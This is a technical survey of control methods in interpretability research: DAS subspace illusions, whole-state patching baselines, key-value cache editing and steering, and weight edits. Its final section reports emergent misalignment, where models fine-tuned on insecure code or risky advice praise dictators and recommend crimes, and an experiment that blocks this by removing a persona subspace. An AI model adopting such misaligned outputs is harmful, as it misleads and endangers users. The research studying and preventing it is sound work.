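*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how a trained subspace can change the answer on new examples and far outperform every random subspace, yet work through a mechanism that the network itself does not use.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when Mary's name comes first in a sentence and −1 when John's does, but it has no effect on the output. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Let the output equal the second coordinate, and let the base activation be h = (1, 0) and the source activation be h* = (−1, 0).

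Swapping the first coordinate gives (−1, 0), swapping the second gives (1, 0), and swapping both gives (−1, 0). The output is 0 each time. Now swap along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The coefficient of h along v is 0.707 and that of h* is −0.707, so

h′ = (1, 0) − 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (0, −1).

The output is now −1. The difference in the first coordinate has changed the second coordinate, which is the same for all ordinary inputs. The output depends on the order of the names only because of the intervention.

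DAS will find the diagonal, because no other direction lowers the output as much. When the space is large, random directions almost never have a comparable effect. Suppose that the activation has 3,072 dimensions and that all but two play no part. The effect of a swap is then twice the product of the direction's coordinates in those two dimensions. For a random direction, each coordinate is typically about 1/√3072 in size, so the effect is about 2/3072, or 0.00065. The trained direction's effect is roughly 1,500 times as large. More random draws would not reveal the problem, because the trained direction does have an unusually large effect, even though the network does not use it to track the names.

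Makelov and colleagues found what looks like a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store, and must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how information about the order of the names travels through the residual stream, and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. That MLP has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

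The researchers trained one DAS direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream after it. They measured how much each swap reduced the log odds in favour of the right name. A reduction of 100% leaves the two names equally likely, and a negative value means the swap increased the log odds.

| Swap | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
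| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on the disconnected part of the direction, and swapping the whole activation does not reproduce it. Makelov and colleagues expect the same result in many MLPs that lie between two communicating parts of a network. Such an MLP receives the information in the residual stream even if it does not use it, and some pattern of its internal activations could write the relevant signal back. A search can find a direction that combines this pattern with the one that carries the unused information.

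### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. Several of them had helped develop DAS. They regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information and argue that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations.

Wu and colleagues use an example from the original study, a network that copies its input x. It has three internal activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third activation obviously carries the signal. But removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping along this vector has only 20% of the original effect, so by that standard the obvious explanation is an illusion.

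The 20% arises because the remaining vector is shorter than 1. When it is rescaled to length 1, as the interchange formula requires, it has 100% of the original effect. But the supposedly illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), which has 100% of the effect after rescaling too. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, which supports the objection but not the 20% figure. In GPT-2, the test can give different results for different directions because the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one.

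Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the small network, because rotating its internal activations would exchange the roles of the two directions. They argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream that bypasses it.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question whether the search found anything in GPT-2's MLP. The swap changed the model's prediction to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find relevant structure. They add that a large percentage reduction in log odds can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds halve, but the model behaves as before. GPT-2, however, starts with a much stronger preference, at average odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing the log odds by 46.7% would lower the odds to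 about 6.5 to 1, which is a substantial effect for one component even if it rarely changes the answer.

Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment. In it, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested each direction on the pair it was trained on. Wu and colleagues argue that a search this narrow can succeed by learning to return one fixed answer. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) partly agree in the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which Geiger co-wrote. They report that the problem seems worst when the search overfits a small dataset.

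Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what researchers want to know. The MLP direction is a discovery for those studying what an intervention can make a network do, but its effect is misleading for those studying how GPT-2 normally picks the right name, because copying the MLP's entire state has no such effect.

### The whole-state patch as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this last comparison into a general reference. A whole-state patch copies everything the network computed at a given place and requires no training. If patching a learned part of the state has a larger effect than patching the whole, they call the difference excess and ask whether it comes from the network or from the training objective.

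To first order, the effects of swapping perpendicular subspaces that together span the whole space add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. Swapping one subspace can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole state only if swapping the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the two-coordinate example, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by −1, swapping along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by +1, and swapping the whole state changes it by 0.

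How far one direction can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction to which the output responds. If all pairs share one such output direction, then

largest effect of one direction / effect of the whole-state patch = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle just before the output, in tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. So even where the network plainly uses the information, a search could find a direction with a substantially inflated effect.

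The test covered 1,168 combinations of model and task across fourteen models. At the last activation before the output, the whole-state patch has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, until the predicted answer is almost certain.

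Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective. Starting from the same random directions, they penalised the squared difference between the effect of the swap and the effect of replacing the input. With the resulting directions, the effect of the swap differed from the whole-state effect by a median of 3%, so the excess came mostly from the original objective.

The DAS directions still exceeded the whole-state effect in all 13 models tested when the task of choosing between two names used new sentence templates. Testing on held-out examples can detect a direction that fits particular names or phrases, but not one that exaggerates the effect for every input.

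The differences were often larger inside the network. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge a film from the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." Copying the whole layer 10 state at the verb from a negative review produced 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while copying only its component along the DAS direction produced 86%.

Across six small models, DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of these combinations, the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect, even when Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched a second region. A dormant pathway would produce this pattern. Most of the DAS effects there were small, and their median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

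Much of the excess came from changes in attention. Fixing all later attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run removed 58% of the total excess, but the whole-state patches kept 90% of their effect. The learned directions often made later positions attend more strongly to the patched position.

Changing the objective also worked inside the network when the target was the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. The results then came close to that effect. Training the subspace swap to match the effect of replacing the entire input still gave larger effects than the whole-state swap at most places, because one place normally contributes only part of the entire input's effect.

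A random subspace can't provide this reference. Its expected effect is k/d of the whole-state effect, so its score is near zero both where the network relies heavily on the state and where it doesn't use it. The whole-state patch distinguishes these cases, but it can't identify which subspace matters because it copies all of them. Testing subspace specificity therefore still requires random or cross-task subspaces.

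Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the learned effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect and not counting any excess over 1 as additional evidence. If patching the whole state has no positive effect, a learned effect should not count as evidence that the network uses that place.

A direction may be correct even if patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole state. Patching the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 reduced the log odds by 140.7%, while patching the whole state reduced them by 123.6%, yet Makelov and colleagues found other evidence that the direction carries the order of the names. The excess may also be noise. A published direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8% on a scale where the whole-state patch scores 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, the direction scored 114.7%, with a 95% interval of 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

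### Giving the control the same training

Another way to account for the search is to give each control an equal search. In its steering experiment, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* chose the best strength for each of the 20 random directions from the same list it used for the steering vector. For DAS, an equal search means training a new subspace for every control. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 trained controls.

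The control search needs a target that doesn't involve the concept, such as arbitrary answers. CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, trains each method on a control task with arbitrary labels and subtracts that score from the one on the real task. It calls the difference selectivity, but this is not behavioural selectivity because it measures how far a method can produce answers unrelated to the task.

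In CausalGym's published results, before the control scores are subtracted, the median score of DAS is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of the whole-state patch at each of nine model sizes. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that after the subtraction, the median ratio is above 1 only for the two smallest models and falls as low as 0.52. Much of the apparent advantage of DAS therefore came from its ability to produce whatever answer researchers trained it to produce.

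These ratios are somewhat uncertain, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mixed up the token positions of the base and the source, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten, the uncorrected DAS score was still higher than the whole-state score at every model size. Arbitrary labels are also an imperfect match for the real task, because an answer to which the model assigns very low probability may be harder to produce than a plausible one. The subtraction would then remove too little.

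Researchers can instead keep the real labels and run the search on an untrained network. CausalGym reports that DAS finds effects at every stage of training, even in a newly initialised model. Such a model's activations still carry information about its input and affect its output, so the search can find a connection between the two.

Makelov and colleagues applied this idea to a single component by drawing random weights for an MLP and scaling them so that its output was as large as that of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP. They trained a DAS subspace on the random MLP's activations and added the change produced by each swap to the real MLP's output. This reduced the log odds of the right name more than the direction from the trained MLP had. The original effect is therefore weak evidence about what the trained MLP learned, and better evidence about its position between two parts of the network that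 exchange information about the names.

Another option is to restrict the directions DAS can search. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate the result of limiting DAS, in a 2,048-dimensional space, to the direction in which the activation changes between inputs plus seven random directions. At an angle of 80 degrees, the largest possible effect falls from 3.38 times the whole-state effect to about 1.03 times. DAS can still find the direction in which the inputs differ, but it has little access to directions that influence the output and don't change between inputs.

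## Interventions on the key-value cache

In the experiments so far, researchers altered activations while the network was computing them. The key-value cache stores keys and values the model has already computed, so researchers can edit it once, after the model has read the prompt, and the model will use the edited version for every later token. Random controls need extra care because attention uses keys and values in different ways, and because each part of the cache has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream.

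### How attention reads the cache

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For each new token, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with the key kⱼ of every token j so far. If the keys have D dimensions, then

scoreⱼ = q·kⱼ / √D,

wⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens),

output = Σ wⱼvⱼ.

The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of the values vⱼ, and another matrix maps it into the residual stream. Storing the keys and values saves the model from recomputing them for each new token (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *KVEraser*).

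If a token has an attention weight of 0.1, adding a vector δ to its value moves the head's output by exactly 0.1δ, and subtracting δ moves it by −0.1δ. Adding δ to every token's value moves the output by δ, because the attention weights add up to 1.

Keys behave differently. Adding δ to one token's key changes its score by a = q·δ/√D, and its weight w becomes

w′ = weᵃ / (1 − w + weᵃ).

If an edit to one key raises its attention score by 2, an attention weight of 0.1 rises to 0.45. If the opposite edit lowers the score by 2, the weight falls to 0.015. Opposite key edits therefore don't have equal and opposite effects, and the average effect of many random key vectors need not be zero, even within a single head. Adding the same vector to every key has no effect, because it changes all of a query's scores by the same amount.

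The direction of a key edit also matters less than one might expect. Let m be the weighted average of the other tokens' values. Editing the key of token j changes the output by

(w′ − w)(vⱼ − m).

For a given query, the output can only move along the line between vⱼ and m, whatever the direction of δ. The key edit determines how far it moves.

Many models, including the Llama and Qwen models discussed here, also rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's position. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) writes the key as R(j)W_K xⱼ and the value as W_V xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input to the attention layer at token j and R(j) is the rotation for that position. The model rotates queries in the same way, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. A quarter turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), so a direction learned from stored keys at one position may be wrong at another. Researchers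 can undo the rotation before learning a subspace or drawing a random one, and reapply it afterwards.

A head's output depends on the order of the stored tokens only through this rotation. Shuffling them leaves the output unchanged as long as each rotated key stays with its own value.

### Rank and strength within a head

Llama-3.1-8B has eight key-value heads at each layer, and each stores 128 numbers for a token's key and another 128 for its value. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. A random subspace of a given rank therefore covers a much larger fraction of a head's key or value space than of the residual stream.

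| Space | Dimensions | Share of squared length in a random rank-4 subspace | Typical distance moved by removing it | Random rank needed to hold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys or values of one head | 128 | 3.1% | 18% of the vector's length | 26 |
| Keys or values of all eight heads | 1,024 | 0.4% | 6% | 205 |
| Residual stream | 4,096 | 0.1% | 3% | 819 |

"Rank 4" is ambiguous in a cache study because it can mean four directions in each of the eight heads or four directions across all eight heads together. The first is a rank-32 edit, and its random subspace contains 3.1% of the cached vector's squared length on average, compared with 0.4% for the second.

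The smaller space makes a fair control easier to find. If a learned rank-4 subspace holds 10% of a value vector's squared length, the Beta distribution given earlier implies that about one random subspace in 95 holds at least as much. At 20%, the figure is one in 76,000, compared with less than one in 10¹⁷² for the residual stream. Researchers can measure these shares on stored values without running the model, so they could draw many subspaces and keep those whose shares match that of the learned one. However, the subspaces they keep would no longer be isotropic. They would be biased towards directions in which the values are large, and might include part of the learned subspace.

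An equal-strength control for values should match the change in what the head writes to the residual stream. The attention weights affect this change, since editing a token that the head ignores does nothing. So does the output matrix, which may amplify some directions more than others. In one case the arithmetic is exact. If P is the projector onto a subspace and researchers remove that subspace from every value a head reads, then

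Σ wⱼ(vⱼ − Pvⱼ) = output − P(output).

The edit has the same effect as removing the subspace from the head's output. With a random rank-4 subspace, the edit removes 3.1% of the output's squared length on average.

The length of an edit to the keys is a poor measure of its strength. In 128 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the query, so a learned key vector of the same length with a cosine of 0.5 would change the score more than five times as much. Removing a random rank-4 subspace from the keys shrinks each score by 3.1% on average, which evens out the attention weights only slightly. If the queries rely on the removed subspace, however, most of the score could disappear. A fair control should therefore match the intervention's effect on the attention weights, measured on queries the model actually produces.

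When an intervention edits several heads, a random control that matches the length of each head's change may still be much weaker overall. If eight heads each change the residual stream by a vector of length 1, and the learned changes all point the same way, their sum has length 8. Independent random changes are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their sum has a length of about √8, or 2.8. Researchers should therefore match the length of the sum as well.

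### Steering through the cache

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, adapted contrastive steering to the cache to make small models reason step by step. The positive prompts contained worked examples with reasoning, and the negative prompts contained the same examples with only the answers. Belitsky and colleagues averaged the differences between the keys at the last token to obtain a key vector for each layer, and did the same for the values. After the model had read a new question, they added both vectors to the stored entries of one token, at every layer:

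K* = K + c_K S_K, V* = V + c_V S_V.

Ordinary activation steering usually adds a steering vector again for every generated token, and its effects can build up through the layers. A single edit to the cache avoids this build-up because the model doesn't recompute stored states. Later tokens still attend to the edited entries at every layer.

The main comparison by Belitsky and colleagues covered six models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and four benchmarks. With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, cache steering improved accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on a set of science questions but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on grade-school maths. They also tested cache steering on larger models and harder benchmarks.

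Belitsky and colleagues mainly compared cache steering with no steering, a prompt asking for reasoning, and activation steering. None of these comparisons shows how much of the gain comes from the particular vectors. They chose the strengths and the composition of the examples by a small search for each model and benchmark. In Kirtane and Huang's experiment, random vectors given an equal search produced nearly 30% of the apparent gain. A control for cache steering would need random key and value vectors at the same token in every layer, matched in strength and tuned by the same search.

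Pustovit found that key edits can be destructive. Pustovit tried to make Qwen3-8B write more defensive code, with error handling and input checks, by adding the difference between caches built from good and bad examples. Editing both keys and values at strength 1.0 produced valid code on only 4 of 15 tasks (27%). With edits to the values alone, all outputs were valid up to strength 2.0, where the score for defensive coding rose from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale of 0 to 9. At strength 3.0, only 20% were valid. Llama-3.1-8B's outputs were still all valid at strength 3.0, but only 27% were valid at 7.0.

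Pustovit attributes the damage to the rotation, since adding keys from different positions mixes incompatible directions. This is plausible, but the softmax could also be the cause, because a moderate change in score can redirect much of a head's attention. Belitsky and colleagues edited keys without a similar collapse, although they edited a single token and tuned the key strength separately. Testing random key vectors that shift attention by the same amount would show whether the collapse depends on the edit's direction. Repeating the edit with the rotation undone would test Pustovit's explanation directly.

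The value vectors may not be specific to defensive coding either. Pustovit built a second vector, for documentation such as comments and type hints, and measured its effect on the defensive-coding score.

| Model | No steering | Defensive-coding vector | Documentation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.47 | 1.87 | 1.93 |

In Llama, the documentation vector did as well as the vector made for the purpose. The difference of 0.06 equals one point on one of the 15 tasks. The two vectors had a cosine of only 0.04, so a shared direction can't easily explain the result. Good code tends to be defensive and well documented, which may be enough to explain it. But random value vectors might also raise the score, and a comparison with no steering can't rule this out.

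Pustovit also tested selectivity by loading facts into the cache and adding a vector that steers toward formal, detailed answers. Without steering, Qwen answered 72.5% of the questions correctly. Accuracy stayed between 72% and 73% at strengths up to 0.7 but fell to 40.5% at 2.0, the strength that had worked best for code. Valid output is therefore weak evidence that an edit leaves other abilities intact.

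### Cached decoding with the cache left alone

*DecodeShare* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more careful comparisons of removal strength, though it edits the residual stream rather than the stored cache. A language model first reads the whole prompt and fills the cache (prefill), then produces one token at a time while reading the cache (decoding). Shao and colleagues removed a subspace from the current token's activation only during decoding. This leaves the prompt's keys and values intact, but the layers above compute the new token's keys and values from the altered activation.

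Researchers looked for directions that a model uses across many tasks. They collected activations during decoding, computed the principal components across all the tasks, and kept those that explained at least 0.1% of the variance in each task. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this left just over 100 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 10.

A subspace chosen in this way holds a disproportionately large share of the squared length, so Shao and colleagues built two controls from principal components outside the shared set. The first had the same rank as the shared subspace, and they scaled up the removal to match the average squared change from removing the shared subspace. The second removed each direction fully and needed 1,843 directions to match that change. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions. At strength 1.0 the shared component becomes zero, and at 1.5 it has half its original size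 and the opposite sign.

| Benchmark | No removal | Shared, 1.0 | Same-rank control, 1.0 | 1,843 other directions | Shared, 1.5 | Same-rank control, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7% | 21.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4% | 27.0% | 41.0% | 46.5% | 26.8% | 28.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2% | 27.2% | 45.4% | 48.0% | 27.8% | 26.6% |
| StrategyQA | 55.5% | 54.9% | 49.2% | 51.5% | 52.7% | 47.7% |
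| AQuA | 17.7% | 16.1% | 18.5% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 18.5% |

On the first three benchmarks, fully removing the shared subspace was much more harmful than either control, so the size of the change doesn't explain the damage. The results on StrategyQA and AQuA provide little evidence, because the model scored close to chance before any removal.

At strength 1.5, the same-rank control did about as much damage as the shared subspace. A large enough reversal evidently harms the model even outside the shared subspace. Testing only strength 1.5 would therefore have shown no effect specific to the shared subspace. The control with more directions stayed near the original accuracy, but it had the same rank, 2,705, at strengths 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0, so it could have matched the size of the change at only one of them at most.

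Shao and colleagues excluded the shared directions from these controls, so the controls are not isotropic draws. An isotropic random subspace of rank 1,843 would contain on average 45% of each shared direction. Their comparison shows that the shared directions matter more than a large set of others, but it does not rank the shared subspace among random ones. In other experiments, they also used random subspaces of the same rank as the shared subspace. With 48 directions, removing the shared subspace lowered average accuracy over seven benchmarks by 19.5 points, while removing a random one raised it by 0.3.

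Shao and colleagues conclude that researchers must learn the subspace from decoding, because a subspace learned from prefill has little effect. Their evidence is mixed. With 48 directions, the prefill subspace had almost no effect. With 126 directions, it lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 55.6% to 20.4%, slightly more than the decoding subspace did (23.8%). On written answers to maths problems, only the decoding subspace seriously harmed performance. The random subspace had little effect in either of these tests.

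Another experiment used questions that the model answered wrongly only after the subspace component was removed. Restoring the component at every step corrected all the answers, and patching the directions outside the subspace corrected none. Both results follow from the arithmetic, since restoring the component rebuilds the original activation and the removal never changed the other directions.

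Random patches are more informative because they show how often a disturbance restores the right answer by luck, which can happen when there are only a few possible answers. Patching a random subspace of equal rank restored 5% of the answers at layer 10 of Llama but 50% at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B.

A component from a different question can also rescue answers. At layer 10 of Llama, it rescued 79% of them on one benchmark, compared with 75% for the question's own component. The later layers may only require the component to be near its usual value. If so, setting it to zero exaggerates its role in any particular decision. Replacing it with its average, as Kousar and Zia did for whole blocks, would test this. The pattern didn't hold at layer 24 of Qwen, where a component from another question rescued only 25% of the answers, compared with 100% for the question's own.

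### Hiding neutral text

Studies that edit the stored cache often use controls other than random subspaces. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, examined what happens when a fact changes and the model can no longer read the old record. In one task, a record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changes it to 18 and tells the model to use the earlier unit. Zhou and colleagues hid the first record by setting its attention scores to negative infinity, which reduces its attention weights to zero. As a control, they hid the same number of tokens in a neutral note that contained neither the answer nor the unit.

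Compared with the control, hiding the old record raised the log odds of the new value over the old one by 7.06 to 22.81 in all eight models. But six models gave fewer complete answers, because they got the unit wrong, left it out or failed to stop writing. With the control mask, every model gave at least 59 complete answers out of 60. When Zhou and colleagues hid only the old number, all eight models answered all 60 questions correctly.

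Hiding the neutral note removes as many tokens by the same operation, but it does not match how much attention those tokens receive. Hiding a token of weight w changes a head's output by w(m − vⱼ), so hiding text that receives little attention disturbs the output only weakly. A closer control would hide irrelevant tokens with the same total weight. In this task, hiding only the number partly makes up for the missing control, because it shows that the lost answers depended on the unit.

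On natural text, Zhou and colleagues used a control closer to a random draw. They compared masks chosen by a program that detects outdated passages with random masks that hid text at the same rate. The program's masks had no clear advantage in any of 14 comparisons.

Hiding a cache entry doesn't remove all of its effect on later output. Li and colleagues describe two ways a passage can affect that output. New tokens can attend to the passage's own keys and values, or to the entries of tokens after the passage, which the model computed while the passage was visible. Zhou and colleagues measured the second effect with questions about earlier facts. They hid the old records, then recomputed all the later entries without them, keeping every position the same. Recomputing the entries lowered accuracy by a further 20 to 41 percentage points in three models. Removing a subspace from a few cached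 tokens can therefore leave the same information elsewhere in the cache.

### Caches from a random run

Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, replaced whole stretches of the cache with entries from another run. Their main model, CODI-GPT2, solves short arithmetic problems in six internal steps that it doesn't write out as text. In one example, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue ones and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 red balls and 13 in total. A second run supplies 11 as the number of remaining red balls. If the copied entries carry that number, the model should now answer 19 (11 + 8).

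Swapping the values that the internal steps wrote to the cache in the last four of the model's twelve layers produced the predicted answer in at least 99.6% of cases. Swapping keys had little effect. As a control, Ding and colleagues used runs that shared only some features with the intended run. Runs that shared only the final answer succeeded in 35–48% of cases in CODI-GPT2 and a similar model. The test scored a short list of possible answers, usually four, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time.

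To test whether the model needed these entries, Ding and colleagues replaced them with entries from a random problem. The random problem used the same sentence template and range of numbers, and the replacement entries came from the same internal step and stretch of the cache.

| Entries replaced from a random problem | Original answer still ranked first | Fall in its log probability |
|---|---|---|
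| Values, last four layers | 21.1% | 13.66 |
| Values, first eight layers | 100% | 0.01 |
| Keys, last four layers | 100% | 0.004 |

Unlike a random vector, a random run keeps the entries realistic, but it doesn't equalise the size of the change. Two problems with the same template have their numbers in the same places, so their keys may produce almost the same attention weights. The key swap may therefore have been a very small intervention, so its lack of effect doesn't show that keys are unimportant. Ding and colleagues likewise conclude only that swapping keys is not enough to transfer the answer.

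A random run also carries its own answer. In another task, two larger models had to follow a chain from a person to a badge to a room. When Ding and colleagues copied the cached question from a random problem, the model gave the random problem's room in all 48 cases, in every test they could interpret. This shows that the swap copied the facts in the question, whichever problem they came from, and not that any disturbance produces the intended answer. The success of the intended swap is therefore poor evidence that the cached question entries hold a hidden reasoning step.

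The result for CODI-GPT2 also depends on the particular trained model. Swapping the values in two late layers worked in 88–91% of cases in the original model but in 5–14% in three newly trained models, which were also accurate at the task. More random runs in the original model could not have revealed this difference.

### Shuffled and delayed caches

Another control reuses the model's own cache. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to speak as a terse nurse and replaced its cache with one from a run as Priya, an anxious graduate of a programming course. They counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "bootcamp", in ten short replies to one question.

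Replacing layers 9–20 produced 15.5 such phrases per 100 words. Replacing the whole cache produced 24.8, but the replies became more repetitive. For comparison, Sun and colleagues shuffled the positions in the nurse's cache or shifted them by one, three or five places. The resulting replies contained at most 0.5 of Priya's phrases per 100 words.

Shuffling and shifting keep the same stored vectors, so the lengths and overall variance match. But they may not disturb the model at all. If the cache stores keys after their rotation, as is usual, and each key moves together with its value, the output of every head stays the same. Sun and colleagues report that the replies remained fluent and on topic, which fits this explanation. To disturb the model, researchers would have to shuffle keys and values separately or give the keys new rotations.

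Even a strong disturbance would be unlikely to produce the word "bootcamp", so this control would be easy to beat. A third persona's cache would be a better comparison, because it would show whether any other persona's cache makes the nurse sound less like herself and more like Priya.

Priya's cache includes the text she has already produced, which may encourage more of the same. In another control, Sun and colleagues ran both personas on an identical sequence of words, so that only the instructions differed. Replacing the cache still shifted a late layer's activations towards Priya, and the same layers mattered most, so the copied text alone doesn't explain the internal shift. The study used only one pair of personas, chosen because they were unusually far apart.

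### Random subspaces inside stored keys and values

Neutral notes, random runs and shuffled caches all act on whole keys and values, so none of them tests whether a few learned directions inside a head matter more than a few random ones. Ding and colleagues came closer by swapping selected heads. Heads ranked by their effect transferred the answer much faster than random sets of the same size. A set of heads is a subspace of the cache, but it contains only whole heads, so this comparison doesn't test directions within a head.

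The late values of CODI-GPT2 would be a good place for a direct test, since swapping them whole almost always works. Each of the model's attention heads has 64 dimensions.

1. Learn a rank-4 subspace of the values in each late head from one set of problems.
2. On new problems, swap only the components in these subspaces and measure the change in the log odds of the predicted answer. Swap the whole values as a reference.
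3. Repeat the swap with 99 sets of random rank-4 subspaces, drawing a new subspace for every head each time.
4. Repeat it with subspaces drawn from each head's high-variance directions, and with random changes scaled to alter the residual stream as much as the learned swap does.
5. Run a separate version for keys, and match the controls on the change in attention weights.

To first order, the plain random swaps should average 4/64, or 6.25%, of the effect of swapping the whole values. If the whole swap raises the log odds by 8, a random one should raise them by about 0.5. This baseline is harder to beat than in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, where the same calculation gives 0.008. With the 99 sets, the p-value can be as low as 0.01. If researchers learn the subspaces by optimising the swap, the controls would need an equal search.

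One could test behavioural selectivity by including in the problems a second quantity that the swap should not change, such as the number of books Alice owns. The model would then answer a question about the books from the same edited cache.

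## Editing weights and constraining training

Editing a model's weights affects every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas editing its cache affects only a single conversation. Researchers can also intervene during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, to change what the model learns. Random controls are possible for both weight edits and interventions during fine-tuning.

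### Random controls for weight updates

Suppose that training changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW. For an input x, the matrix's output then changes by ΔWx. If P projects onto a subspace of the output space, the update splits into two parts:

ΔW = PΔW + (ΔW − PΔW).

The first part changes the output only inside the subspace, and the second only outside it. Deleting the first part stops the update from writing to the subspace. The control instead deletes the part of the update that lies in a random subspace of equal rank. Projecting a matrix projects each of its columns, so the k/d rule still applies, and a random subspace of rank k holds on average k/d of the update's squared length (the sum of its squared entries).

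Other studies edit selected columns of a weight matrix W. The output Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … is the sum of the columns wᵢ, each multiplied by the input coordinate xᵢ. The control can change the same number of columns as the edit does, by random vectors of the same lengths. As in steering, researchers choose these lengths, so matching rank does not conflict with matching strength.

### Removing a persona during fine-tuning

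Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for the broad change in behaviour. In the first, the bad examples shift the model's representation of the kind of author it is writing as, which affects its answers on every topic. In the second, fine-tuning changes whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect other behaviour. If the first explanation is right, the representation should exist before fine-tuning, and blocking it should prevent the broad change. Nadaf therefore extracted the persona subspaces from a model that had not yet been fine-tuned on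 the bad examples.

In the main experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice while projecting a persona subspace of rank 4 or less out of every activation at layers 18, 24 and 30 on every training step. The projection also blocked gradients along these directions. Nadaf switched it off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without the subspace. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as broadly misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold was there to exclude garbled text.

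| Time of removal | Nothing removed | Persona subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Only while answering, after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |

The second row is for a model that other researchers had already fine-tuned. Removing the subspace from it eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The experiment can't show whether this is because the fine-tuned model also expresses the behaviour in other ways or because removing the subspace after fine-tuning is a weaker intervention.

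Removing the persona subspace during fine-tuning also gave 0.0% misalignment in a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, compared with 25.9% without the removal. Misalignment stayed near zero after a second pass through the financial data. It was still 0.0% when Nadaf first made the subspace perpendicular to a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character. The original subspace overlaps with that direction, so this result makes it less likely that the removal worked by disrupting the assistant character.

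The random control is weaker than its 27.5% result makes it appear, because it removed far less of the activation and consisted of a single draw. In another experiment, which avoids the first problem, Nadaf added the main persona direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning, at the same three layers. The control was a random vector of equal length. The dose is the vector's length as a fraction of a typical activation's length.

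| Dose | Misaligned, persona | Coherent, persona | Misaligned, random | Coherent, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
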